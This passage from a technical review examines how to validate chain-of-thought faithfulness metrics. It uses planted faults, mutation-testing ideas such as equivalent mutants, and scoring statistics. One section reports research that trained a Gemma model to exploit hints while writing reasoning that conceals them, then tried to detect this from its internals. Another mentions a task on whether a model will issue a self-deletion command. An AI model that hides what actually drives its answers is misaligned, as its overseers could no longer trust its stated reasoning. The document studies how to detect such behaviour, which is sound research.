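Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and RelP is a related method that assigns relevance to the fields. When the rationale was absent or misleading, these two methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points over the examples alone. The other methods gave no reliable gain. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, but the differences are probably more certain than that because all the methods were tested on the same models and examples.

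The baseline rule matters most in the faithful condition. RelP beat the ten examples alone by 6.4 points there, its largest gain, but asking the model did even better. No method in the main table received both a rationale and a tool's output, so this comparison does not show whether RelP would add anything to a faithful rationale.

The gains look smaller against another baseline, a program Zhong and colleagues wrote that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. It has no access to the model's internals, but it scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones. Plain gradients did not beat this program by more than a point in any condition, and RelP was only 0.2 points ahead in the misleading one. The program has an advantage because it searches only for trees, and the rule is a tree. Even so, its score suggests that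 some of the gain from gradients comes from information that GPT-5.1 could have extracted from the examples.

The case for gradients is stronger when proposed rules are scored on whether they include the right fields. This score, F1, combines the share of included fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are included. Without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone and 68.0% for the tree-searching program. On the deepest trees, RelP improved the field score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6, because it helped to find the right fields but ten examples were too few to work out how four fields combine.

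### Why most tools added little

Zhong and colleagues then examined the scores that each tool assigns to individual fields. They used five fields from the car scenario across 80 models, and calculated how much of the variation in the scores depends on which field it is, on the value the field takes, and on whether the model's rule uses it:

| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
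|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, unweighted | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, selected by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A useful tool should give colour a high score in a model that decides by colour and a low score in one that does not. RelP's scores largely follow this pattern. The logit lens tends to give a field a similar score whether or not the model's rule uses it, so its scores mostly show that the model has represented the input.

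The decomposition explains well why the logit lens failed, but not why the gradient-selected SAE features did, since their scores depend on almost none of the factors in the table of variances. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE features break up the gradient poorly. The SAEs may also have fit the fine-tuned model poorly, because other researchers had trained them on Gemma 2 before fine-tuning added the planted rules. The table does not cover circuit tracing, so that method's poor result remains unexplained.

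Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying 78 variations on a method that started with gradients and the model's rationale. The best version beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points, and the search found no new source of useful information inside the model.

### A model trained to hide its use of hints

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar planted a fault in reasoning that comes before the answer. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions the hints. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

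The 60-point gap is much stronger evidence of a hint's influence than the occasional switches in ordinary models. At least 61% (60 / 98) of the correct answers with hints depended on the hint. The model might have reached the others unaided, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the trace is unfaithful. Questions with a wrong hint would give cleaner labels.

Singhal and Kumar then looked for the hidden behaviour with *transcoders*, which approximate a model's internal computation using sparse features. Other researchers had trained these transcoders on the original Gemma 3, so fine-tuning has probably added new computation wherever the transcoders reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations badly. The reconstruction errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two transcoder features were active in the fine-tuned model on every tested prompt but were never active in the original model.

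This shows that something changed, but not that the change concerns hints. The hint-specific signal was about a tenth of the total change, and the transcoders could not separate it from harmless changes in answer format. Singhal and Kumar nevertheless conclude that the model has a general concealment mechanism, because the pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and wrong hints (correlation 0.971). A change of format would produce the same similarity, so the correlation is weak evidence for concealment. A better control would be a model with the same training and answer format but no hints to exploit. Even then, training the behaviour in another way might leave different signs.

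By the baseline rule, the transcoders have also not yet added much, because anyone who can add and remove hints can tell from the answers alone that the model relies on them. An internal method would add something if it worked when the researcher did not know the hint, or if it identified which individual answers depended on the hint.

### Nine tasks where reading the trace is not enough

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues chose tasks on which a language model that reads the trace does badly, so that other methods have room to improve on it. Eight of the tasks use traces from Qwen3-32B, and one uses conversations with Gemma 3. In every task, the researchers established the answer by experiment instead of asking a judge:

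| What the method has to determine | How the researchers know |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is about to stop reasoning | 50 new continuations from the same point |
| Whether Gemma will issue a command to delete itself after repeated criticism | 30 new continuations |
| Whether a trace will make the model report more or less confidence than usual | 100 ordinary runs, compared with 15 that reuse the trace |
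| Whether the user's opinion swayed the answer | 50 runs with the opinion and 50 without |
| Whether a Stanford professor's opinion swayed the answer | 50 runs with the opinion and 50 without |
| Whether the answer is unusual for this model | At least 200 runs on the question |
| Whether the trace is unusually long or short | 200 runs on the question |
| How undecided the model is partway through | The answer probabilities when it has to answer at once |
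| Which earlier sentences the model needs | The change in its predictions when sentences are missing |

Only the tasks with an opinion in the prompt plant a cause and test whether a method can detect its influence. The other tasks test whether a method can extract information about the model that is hard to infer from the text.

For the seven yes-or-no tasks, the main score multiplies the share of positive cases a method detects by the share of negative cases it rejects, so false alarms count as heavily as misses. A method that detects 80% of positives and rejects 60% of negatives scores 0.48. Random guessing scores 0.25, and always answering yes scores 0. Ivanova and colleagues also tested each method on a different kind of data, such as physical common sense instead of moral dilemmas, to see whether it had learned more than patterns specific to its training data.

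They compared GPT-5.2, which read the traces, with probes on the model's activations and with *TF-IDF*, a classifier that uses only how often words appear. The alternatives beat GPT-5.2 most clearly at predicting the end of reasoning. Half of the test cases were positive, but GPT-5.2 classified between 67% and 100% of all cases as positive, depending on the set-up. The probes had an AUROC above 0.90 even when trained on other kinds of problem. However, they were trained on 46,160 examples, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most, and the test set contained only 58 cases.

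In the task with the professor, the opinion always pointed to the correct answer. In an easier version with wrong hints, GPT-5.2 reached an AUROC above 0.96, partly because it could check whether the answer was right. With correct hints, it scored 0.77 on familiar data, compared with 0.66 for a linear probe and 0.65 for TF-IDF. On physical common-sense questions, GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46 and TF-IDF to 0.40. A probe that uses activations from the whole trace scored highest, at 0.67.

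The labels for individual traces in these tasks are less certain than the experiments behind them. In the user-opinion task, the model had to give the suggested answer less than 15% of the time without the opinion and at least 30 percentage points more often with it, so the opinion must have affected at least two thirds of the traces labelled as swayed on each question. The professor task doesn't limit how often the model can give the hinted answer without the hint. If the model chose that answer 60% of the time without the hint and 90% with it, the hint may have influenced as few as a third of the hinted answers it gave when the hint was present. Ivanova and colleagues adjust the detection rates to allow for this, but the adjustment cannot identify which traces are mislabelled.

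Every method failed on several tasks. None scored above 0.48 at predicting the model's reported confidence, even on familiar data, and all were near or below chance on new data. For estimating how undecided the model was, the best probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar questions but did worse on new ones than always predicting the average. On unusual answers, TF-IDF's score changed least between familiar and new data, but only because it was at chance, about 0.25, on both. A single trace may not contain the information these tasks require.

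*When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which covered five tasks, favoured classifiers trained for each task. In its 2026 conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, classifiers, language-model readers and an agent with interpretability tools each did best on some tasks. Human reviewers often did no better than chance, and a combination of all the methods beat them on six of the seven tasks. The researchers selected tasks that are hard to solve by reading, so these results cannot show how often reading a trace fails in ordinary use.

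The task with the user's opinion also shows that the baseline should include simple measurements of the model's behaviour. Ivanova and colleagues found that the model tended to be less certain throughout its reasoning when the opinion swayed it. A classifier that used only this uncertainty, measured by making the model answer early, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new data and was competitive with their best methods. A probe with a similar score may therefore have detected the model's uncertainty rather than its deference to the user.

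## Checking that a planted fault changed the computation

A planted fault is useful only if it changes how the model reaches its answer. If a faithfulness metric gives the same score before and after a researcher edits a model, the metric may have failed to detect the fault, or the edit may not have changed how the model reaches its answer. The same uncertainty arises with interpretability methods and in software testing, where an edited program that behaves exactly like the original is called an equivalent mutant.

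### How testers deal with equivalent mutants

No procedure can decide for every program and mutant whether the two are equivalent. *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, by Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, credits this result to Budd and Angluin (1982). To see why it holds, suppose an operator alters the last line of a program, just after a call to another routine. If the routine finishes, the mutant gives a different result, but if the routine runs forever, the mutant is equivalent because the program never reaches the altered line. A general test for equivalence would therefore also determine whether any given routine finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

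Testers rely on partial solutions. One is to inspect mutants by hand, which is slow and error-prone. For *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) spent more than 160 hours judging 1,992 mutants of Java programs, about five minutes each. In a 1980 study of 50 mutants, described by Papadakis and colleagues, testers were right about 80% of the time.

Papadakis and colleagues used a compiler to detect some equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program. They compiled each mutant and compared its machine code with the original's. If the two are identical, the mutant is certainly equivalent. This check found about 30% of the equivalent mutants in a set of C programs that had been analysed by hand. For Java, Kushigian and colleagues estimate that it finds only 3% to 5%, compared with 29% for their own set of ten targeted checks.

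Language models find more equivalent mutants than the compiler check does, but with less certainty. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, trained small code models to recognise these mutants. The best F1 scores were 87% for Java and 92% for C, compared with 51% and 10% for the compiler check. The comparison understates the compiler check's performance, because they counted every mutant that failed to compile as an error. A model can also mislabel a real fault as equivalent and cause it to be discarded, which cannot happen when equivalence is judged by identical machine code.

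None of these shortcuts carries over easily to planted faults. Comparing a neural network's weights with the originals shows only that someone edited them.

### The effect on the score

Suppose a metric detects 60 of 100 planted faults and so scores 60%. If 20 of the 40 faults it missed never changed the computation, the score should be 60 / 80, or 75%. If the researcher can't tell which of the 40 changed the computation, the true score could be anything from 60% to 100%.

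Equivalent mutants skew results most among the mutants that survive testing. Kushigian and colleagues give an example in which 5% of all mutants are equivalent and a test suite kills 80%, so equivalent mutants make up a quarter of the survivors. They estimate that about 3% of mutants in a typical Java project are equivalent, while Papadakis and colleagues estimate 8% to 25%. The estimates differ partly because of the choice of mutation operators, since some older ones produce many equivalent mutants.

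A noisy metric can flag a model whose computation never changed, whereas no test can kill an equivalent mutant. If the computation never changed in 5 of the 60 detections in the example and in 15 of the misses, the score on the valid faults would be 55 / 80, or 69%. A researcher should check every planted fault before running the metric, because checking only the misses can raise the score but never lower it.

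### Why a fault may leave no trace

In mutation testing, a test can detect a mutant (a deliberately altered copy of a program) only if it runs the altered code, the alteration changes the program's state, and that change reaches an output the test checks. A planted fault can fail to have a detectable effect at similar points.

An edit meant to plant a fault can change a model's weights without changing its computation. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug that had this effect in a widely used library for image-generating models. One function merged three layers into one but left the old layers in place. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, then attached its updates to the old layers, which no longer affected the output. Training ran without errors, and the only visible sign of trouble was that the model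 behaved as before.

A model can also accept an edit while a redundant path preserves the old computation. This could happen with the Causal Diagnosticity edit that makes Lyon the capital of France, which is meant to change the model's reason for matching Paris with France. If the model was already relying on Paris being a city, it would accept the new fact and compute the answer as before. The answer is "France" in every case, so we can't tell from it whether the computation changed.

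In the remaining case, the computation changes but no ordinary input reveals it. In the arithmetic task, for example, a model trained only on noise-free chains can compute the answer from the written step, from the question, or from a mixture of the two. Wang and colleagues point out that all of these solutions would reach zero training loss and write perfectly consistent chains. For any question, noise-free data contain only one of the 97 possible values of the step, so they don't determine what the model does with the other 96.

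A stepwise and a skip-step model that both fit these data perfectly are *observationally equivalent*, because they give the same outputs on every ordinary input, but not *interventionally equivalent*, because they respond differently when someone changes a step in the process. Observational equivalence is usually the right standard for ordinary software. Kushigian and colleagues had to decide whether a mutant that gives the same result ten times more slowly is equivalent, and chose to ignore timing and hidden internal state. That choice would be a mistake here, because faithfulness concerns the process itself. The skip-step model is a valid planted fault, and a particularly good one, because a metric cannot detect it from the model's answers to ordinary questions. Faults should be excluded from the score if the edit failed or a redundant path preserved the old computation, but faults that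 change the computation without changing ordinary outputs should be kept.

### Checking that an edit took

Jahan and colleagues planted bugs in small transformers and checked each one in two steps. They first confirmed that the edit had changed only the intended weights, by the intended amount, or only the intended operation. This step catches programming mistakes but would miss some edits that have no effect. In the LoRA bug, for example, the weights changed, but the model had stopped using them.

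Zaman and Srivastava checked fact edits using the model's *perplexity*, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. If an edit has worked, the explanation that matches it should have a lower perplexity than the one that conflicts with it. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than 50% of the analogy pairs.

Failed edits limit the score that even a perfect metric can reach. If the edits fail in 40 of 100 pairs and the metric is at chance on those, its D will be 0.80.

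Perplexity is only a rough guide, as Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge. The two analogy explanations are worded differently, and a model may assign a higher probability to a familiar sentence about Paris being the capital even after the edit has worked. Comparing each explanation's perplexity before and after the edit would partly correct for this. A harder problem is that perplexity shows at most that the model has learned the new fact. The model may still use something else to answer the question, so the check can detect a failed edit but not a redundant path.

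### Repeated training and the limits of five runs

Jahan and colleagues' second step was to test whether the planted bug changed the model's performance. Training is partly random, so they trained each faulty model five times and paired each run with a clean run that used the same random seed. They then applied a *sign-flip test* to the five differences in performance.

Suppose the fault lowers accuracy by 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2 percentage points in the five pairs. If the fault had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be a drop or a gain of the same size. That gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations, and only the observed one, with five drops, has an average drop this large. The one-sided p-value, the chance of an average drop at least this large if the fault had no effect, is therefore 1/32, or about 0.031.

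With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. The next smallest is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A fault therefore counts as detected only if all five differences are in the expected direction, and even one small reversal or tie makes it fail the test. A fault that lowers accuracy in 90% of pairs will pass only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. With six pairs, the two smallest p-values would be 1/64 and 2/64, so a fault could pass despite one small reversal.

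The test depends on how consistent the drop is, not how large, so a drop of a tenth of a point in every pair would pass. About 1 in 32 faults with no effect would also pass by chance. Jahan and colleagues ran the test on pairs of clean models to check how often ordinary training noise produces a pass.

Jahan and colleagues found that many planted faults had no clear effect. The test detected 1,598 of 1,955 faults (82%) in encoders, which are transformers that classify text, but only 1,180 of 2,141 (55%) in decoders, which generate it. Faults in the scores that control attention were the hardest to detect in decoders. The researchers suggest that softmax, the function that turns these scores into proportions, absorbs part of the change.

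They discarded every fault that the test did not detect, because they could not label it reliably. This suits their aim of training a tool that diagnoses bugs. In a test of faithfulness metrics, the same rule would remove subtle faults along with those that had no effect, making the metrics look better than they are. It would also discard the skip-step model trained on noise-free chains, which is as accurate as the stepwise model. For faithfulness, the check should measure how the model responds to an intervention, such as how often its answer follows a replaced step.

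The computation required is another obstacle. Building the benchmark took about 27,000 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips, although none of the models had more than 125 million parameters. Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model five times for each fault. They can repeat an edit that needs less computation or sample many answers from one edited model, but the samples show only how consistently that model behaves, not whether the same edit would work again.

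### Comparing models from the inside

Even when two models behave alike, their activations may reveal that they work differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to test for such differences without first working out how either model works.

Their test task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence and two that count the numbers to look for duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer, then used Gupta and colleagues' method to train 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures but the same mechanism. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy barely helps identify which program a model follows.

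Their score, called *congruity*, compares two models, A and B, as follows:

1. Make a variant of A by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether A's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of B. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

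If w is the share of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant, then

congruity = 1 − |2w − 1|.

If A and B work the same way, B should be as close to A as A's own variant is, so w is about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, w is 1 and congruity is 0.

Congruity was high between models built from the same program, but it averaged 0.43 between models that used different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The method also worked on ordinary language models that complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

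A researcher could use the same comparison on a model before and after planting a fault. Low congruity would be good evidence that the computation had changed, even if every answer stayed the same. High congruity would be harder to interpret, because the edited model shares nearly all its weights with the original, and their activations may remain similar even if the model now gives its answer for a different reason. The score of 0.43 also does not settle whether two ways of sorting count as the same computation, which depends on how much detail the researcher wants from an explanation.

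The method also requires knowing which parts of a model do not matter for the task. Sun and Toneva got this information from published circuits for GPT-2 and Pythia, but nobody has such a circuit for most reasoning tasks. The clean results on the 600 models may also be partly due to their training, since training many models to match the same program's internal steps could make their activations unusually alike.

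### Labels that come from the metric's own test

After confirming that an edit changed something, a researcher still has to label the trace. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes current metrics as only proxies for faithfulness, so taking the label from one of them is risky, but there is no agreed standard to use instead.

Suppose a researcher replaces a written step with a wrong one, sees that the answer stays the same, and labels the trace unfaithful. Using that label, the researcher then evaluates the added-mistakes test, which also puts an error into the trace and checks whether the answer changes. The label and the test result will almost always agree, even when both are wrong, because they come from nearly the same experiment. For example, on the arithmetic questions that end by multiplying by 0, a model that follows every written step would be labeled unfaithful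 and would also fail the test.

This kind of circularity is an old problem in research on explanations. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes the same objection to evaluations that alter an input to see which parts matter. Some explanation methods also work by altering the input, so a high score may only mean that the method resembles the metric.

Independent confirmation of the label requires evidence that could contradict it. For the arithmetic models, one option is to change the question but keep the step. If the question changes from 2 × 9 − 19 to 3 × 9 − 19 and the step remains 18 − 19, a stepwise model still answers 96, while a skip-step model answers 8. This test differs from a metric that edits the trace, and it works as long as the two ways of reasoning predict different answers. Evidence from inside the model, such as whether blocking attention to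 the step changes the answer, would be even more independent.

A researcher can also make an explanation unfaithful by withholding information from the model that generates it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) uses this approach for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The generator normally receives both sentences and the answer, but for the unfaithful cases it receives only one of the three. An explanation generated from the answer alone cannot report how the sentences led to it, except by luck. The label comes from how the explanation was produced, so it doesn't depend on a metric. The approach is less useful for producing faithful controls, because a generator that receives all the information may still write an unfaithful explanation.

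Human labels are independent of a metric's intervention too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares metrics with human judgments of 1,304 traces from the FaithCoT-Bench benchmark. But such labels may partly measure plausibility. The benchmark's documentation also gave meanings for four of the label codes that did not match its data, and the maintainers later corrected the documentation.

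### When a metric reacts to the wrong change

A metric can also respond to an edit for reasons unrelated to the planted fault. The clearest evidence concerns FUR, in which Tutek and colleagues erase one step of a trace from the model's weights and treat a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference by erasing things that should not matter.

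In one control, they erased an unrelated sentence of similar length from another trace. In the other, they shuffled the words of the original step, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. They used three Llama models and four sets of questions. The table shows how often at least one erasure changed the model's answer:

| Model | Original step | Unrelated sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
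| 3 billion parameters | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| 8 billion | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| 70 billion | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, erasing unrelated sentences changed answers 61% as often as erasing the real steps did. In one example, the model had correctly chosen eyeglasses as an object that refracts light. Erasing a sentence about how long something takes to decompose changed that answer.

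The way FUR combines its results probably explains part of this. It erases each step in five rounds and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes after any of them, so a trace with five steps has 25 chances to pass. If each round had an independent 1% chance of changing the answer by accident, 22% of such traces would pass by accident. The rounds are not independent, but longer traces and their controls did pass more often, which fits this explanation. Tutek and colleagues' check on unrelated answers would not have prevented this, because it accepted settings that changed up to 5.5% of those answers.

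Mitsuhashi and colleagues propose subtracting the control rate from the original rate. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this leaves 14.2 points with the unrelated sentence as the control and 11.6 with the shuffled step. Both are better estimates than 36.3%, but they are inexact because a model may recover the meaning of a shuffled sentence, and some unrelated sentences may disturb the weights more than others, as Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge. The subtraction also gives only an average, so it doesn't show which traces passed by accident.

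The largest model's results are the hardest to interpret. Subtracting the unrelated-sentence control leaves only 1.9 points, and on one set of questions the unrelated sentences changed more answers than the real steps did. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, so erasing one piece of knowledge makes little difference. They have not tested this explanation, which would be another case of the redundant-path problem. They also reused the training settings of the 8-billion-parameter model, which may not suit a larger one, although they report no sign that the erasures were too weak.

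Other metrics may have similar problems. Zaman and Srivastava suspected that truncation sometimes lowers a model's confidence simply because it leaves a sentence unfinished. When they cut the explanations off at more natural points, the difference between their two models' scores shrank on every task except analogies.

The same controls are useful when planting a fault. A researcher can make both the edit meant to change the model's reasoning and a sham edit of the same size with unrelated content. If a metric's score falls equally after both, the drop shows that the model was disturbed but not that the trace became unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava found that many traces that omit a hint are faithful according to FUR. Their finding needs a similar check because their models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' tests at those sizes, erasing an unrelated sentence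 changed between 22% and 46% of the answers.

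## Scoring a metric on planted faults

The mutation score is easy to calculate once a researcher has discarded the planted faults that left the computation unchanged. But a metric that flags every trace scores 100%, so a verdict on a metric also has to include the controls. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in language models that grade answers, where a judge that marks every answer correct gives an estimated accuracy of 100%, whatever the true figure is.

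### Sensitivity and specificity

Two rates describe a metric that gives yes-or-no verdicts:

sensitivity = valid planted faults flagged / all valid planted faults

specificity = controls not flagged / all controls

Sensitivity is another name for the mutation score. In an invented example used throughout the rest of this section, a metric flags 60 of 80 valid planted faults and 15 of 100 controls. Its sensitivity is 60 / 80, or 0.75, and its specificity is 85 / 100, or 0.85.

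*Youden's J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.60 here. J is 0 for a metric that flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random. If every control is the clean original of one fault, J equals Mohammadi's paired discrimination.

When unfaithful traces are rare, even a useless metric can have high accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the verdicts of eleven detection methods with the labels of two expert annotators. On algebra problems answered by GPT-4o-mini, the truncation test agreed with the annotators 89% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was slightly below zero.

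### How many flags are right

Someone who uses a metric wants to know how likely a flagged trace is to be unfaithful. This probability, the *positive predictive value*, depends on how common unfaithful traces are. Suppose 5% of traces in use are unfaithful and the metric from the example checks 2,000 traces. It flags 75 of the 100 unfaithful traces and 285 of the 1,900 faithful ones, so only 75 of its 360 flags, or 21%, are correct.

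| Share of traces that are unfaithful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 44% (the validation set) | 80% |
| 33% | 71% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 5% |

The 80% in the top row doesn't measure how the metric would perform in ordinary use, because it depends on how many faults and controls the researcher chose to include. In the 5% case, an unflagged trace is faithful 98.5% of the time, but 95% of all traces in that case are faithful anyway.

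The true share of unfaithful traces is unknown and depends on how faithfulness is defined. Shen and colleagues' annotators labelled 389 of 1,183 traces (33%) unfaithful, while METR found almost no failures on its relaxed test.

The proportion of buggy programs in a test set can greatly affect how often a bug detector's warnings are right. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) tested a detector on equal numbers of correct programs and programs with real bugs. When they added enough correct code to match real software, where correct programs may outnumber buggy ones by 2,000 to 1, only 3% of the detector's warnings were right.

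The two rates can also be used to estimate how many traces are unfaithful. Lee and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

share unfaithful = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / J.

In the example, the metric flags 18% of the traces in use, so the corrected share is (0.18 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.60, or 5%. The correction is unreliable when the rates are estimated from few cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalogue with only three labelled cases of one class, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

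Using the same error rates to compare two models also fails if the rates differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well one language model graded biology answers from two others. The grader's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. On these answers, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the less accurate one. A researcher who measures a metric's sensitivity on one edited model should therefore measure it again before using the metric on another.

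### How many faults and controls a study needs

With 80 faults and 100 controls, the rates in the example are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, are 0.65 to 0.83 for sensitivity and 0.77 to 0.91 for specificity. At a 5% base rate, the share of flags that are correct could be from about 14% to 30%. Almost all of this range comes from the false-alarm rate, which is based on only 15 flagged controls. To learn how much to trust a flag, the researcher should add controls before faults.

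The estimate that 5% of traces are unfaithful is even less certain. Lee and colleagues' interval, which allows for error in both rates, runs from 0% to about 15%. The sample sizes below follow from the usual formulas:

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity near 0.75, to within 5 points | About 290 valid faults |
| Specificity near 0.85, to within 5 points | About 200 controls |
| Share of unfaithful traces near 5%, to within 5 points, with J at 0.60 | About 500 controls |
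| Evidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% | About 300 controls with no false alarm |

Lee and colleagues give a lower figure of about 200 labelled cases for an interval narrower than 0.1. But in their setting the estimated share is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

A metric with a sensitivity of 0.75 would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% for 90% of its flags to be right at a 5% base rate. Showing a rate that low would take nearly 700 controls with no false alarms. It will also be necessary to plant more faults than the table indicates, because some will be invalid. If 55% pass the validity check, as in Jahan and colleagues' decoders, 290 valid faults require about 530 attempts.

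These figures are calculated as if the cases were independent, but ten faults planted in the same question are not. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions many times, keeping all of each question's traces together, and recalculate the score each time. This made little difference in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, where one interval changed from 0.633–0.721 to 0.633–0.726. It could matter more when a few questions supply most of the faults.

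Scores are imprecise when one class has very few examples, even if the total is large. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors of false answers on 200 questions per model, but the models answered only 5 to 12 correctly. The confidence intervals for the detectors' scores were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, and no detector was clearly the best.

### When a pairwise score and an AUROC disagree

If a metric gives a number, its sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold the researcher chooses for flagging. *AUROC* does not require a threshold. For planted faults, it is the probability that the metric gives a randomly chosen fault a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half.

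An AUROC below 0.5 (chance level) means that the metric tends to rank unfaithful traces above faithful ones. In *Two Regimes*, a metric that removes one step at a time and measures the change in the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.349 against human labels. According to the paper, a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, so its answer hardly changes. The AUROC was also below 0.5 on traces labelled by whether a hint had changed the answer, so the result does not depend on human labels alone.

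The pairwise score D compares two explanations of the same answer, so anything about the question that raises or lowers both scores cancels out. AUROC also compares traces from different questions, where these effects don't cancel. For example, a metric's scores for faithful traces might be spread evenly from 0 to 1, depending on the question, and fall by 0.1 whenever the trace is unfaithful. It would rank every pair correctly, so D would be 1, but its AUROC would be only about 0.60. Such a metric could help someone choose between two explanations of the same answer, but not someone who has a single trace. BARTScore showed a similar gap in the BUMP study of summaries.

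A score can also have a high AUROC without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a confidence score meant to identify correct answers. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets one right nine times, and all ten answers score 1. It gets the other right once, and all ten answers score 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, because the score only identifies the easier question.

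Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that covers both cases:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

For planted faults, λ is the share of fault–control pairs in which both traces come from the same question. If 80 questions supply one fault and one control each, 80 of the 6,400 pairs match, so λ is 1/80. The within-question AUROC then equals D and contributes almost nothing to the pooled AUROC.

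Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts from the first few tokens of a trace whether the answer will be right. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor given each task's difficulty but no information about the run reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

The same thing can happen with planted faults if they come from harder questions than the controls. *Two Regimes* took its hinted traces from problems the models had failed without a hint, and its controls from problems they had solved. Classifiers given only the questions reached AUROCs of about 0.65. Taking a fault and a control from every question removes this difference. Reporting both D and AUROC then shows whether the metric also works across questions.

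### Faults of known size

A researcher can also vary the size of a planted fault and check whether a metric's score changes with it. This is easy to do on Wang and colleagues' arithmetic task, with a short program in place of a trained model. When the question and the written step imply different answers, the program gives the stepwise answer probability 1 − a and the skip-step answer probability a. It relies entirely on the step at a = 0 and ignores it at a = 1.

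In 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19, both ways of reasoning lead to 96, so the program gives 96 a probability of 1. The researcher then replaces the 18 with a random number from 0 to 96:

- With probability 1/97, the new number is 18 again, and the probability of 96 stays at 1.
- With probability 96/97, it is a different number. Subtracting 19 modulo 97 then gives a different stepwise answer, so the probability of 96 falls to a.

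The average probability of 96 after the replacement is 1/97 + a × 96/97. Subtracting this from 1 gives

expected drop = (1 − a) × 96/97.

This is linear in a. The rate at which the top answer stays the same, which Wang and colleagues call INR, instead jumps from 1/97 to 1 as a passes 0.5. Below 0.5, the stepwise answer is more probable, so 96 stays on top only when the draw is 18 again. Above 0.5, 96 always stays on top.

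| a | Expected drop | INR | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.51 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

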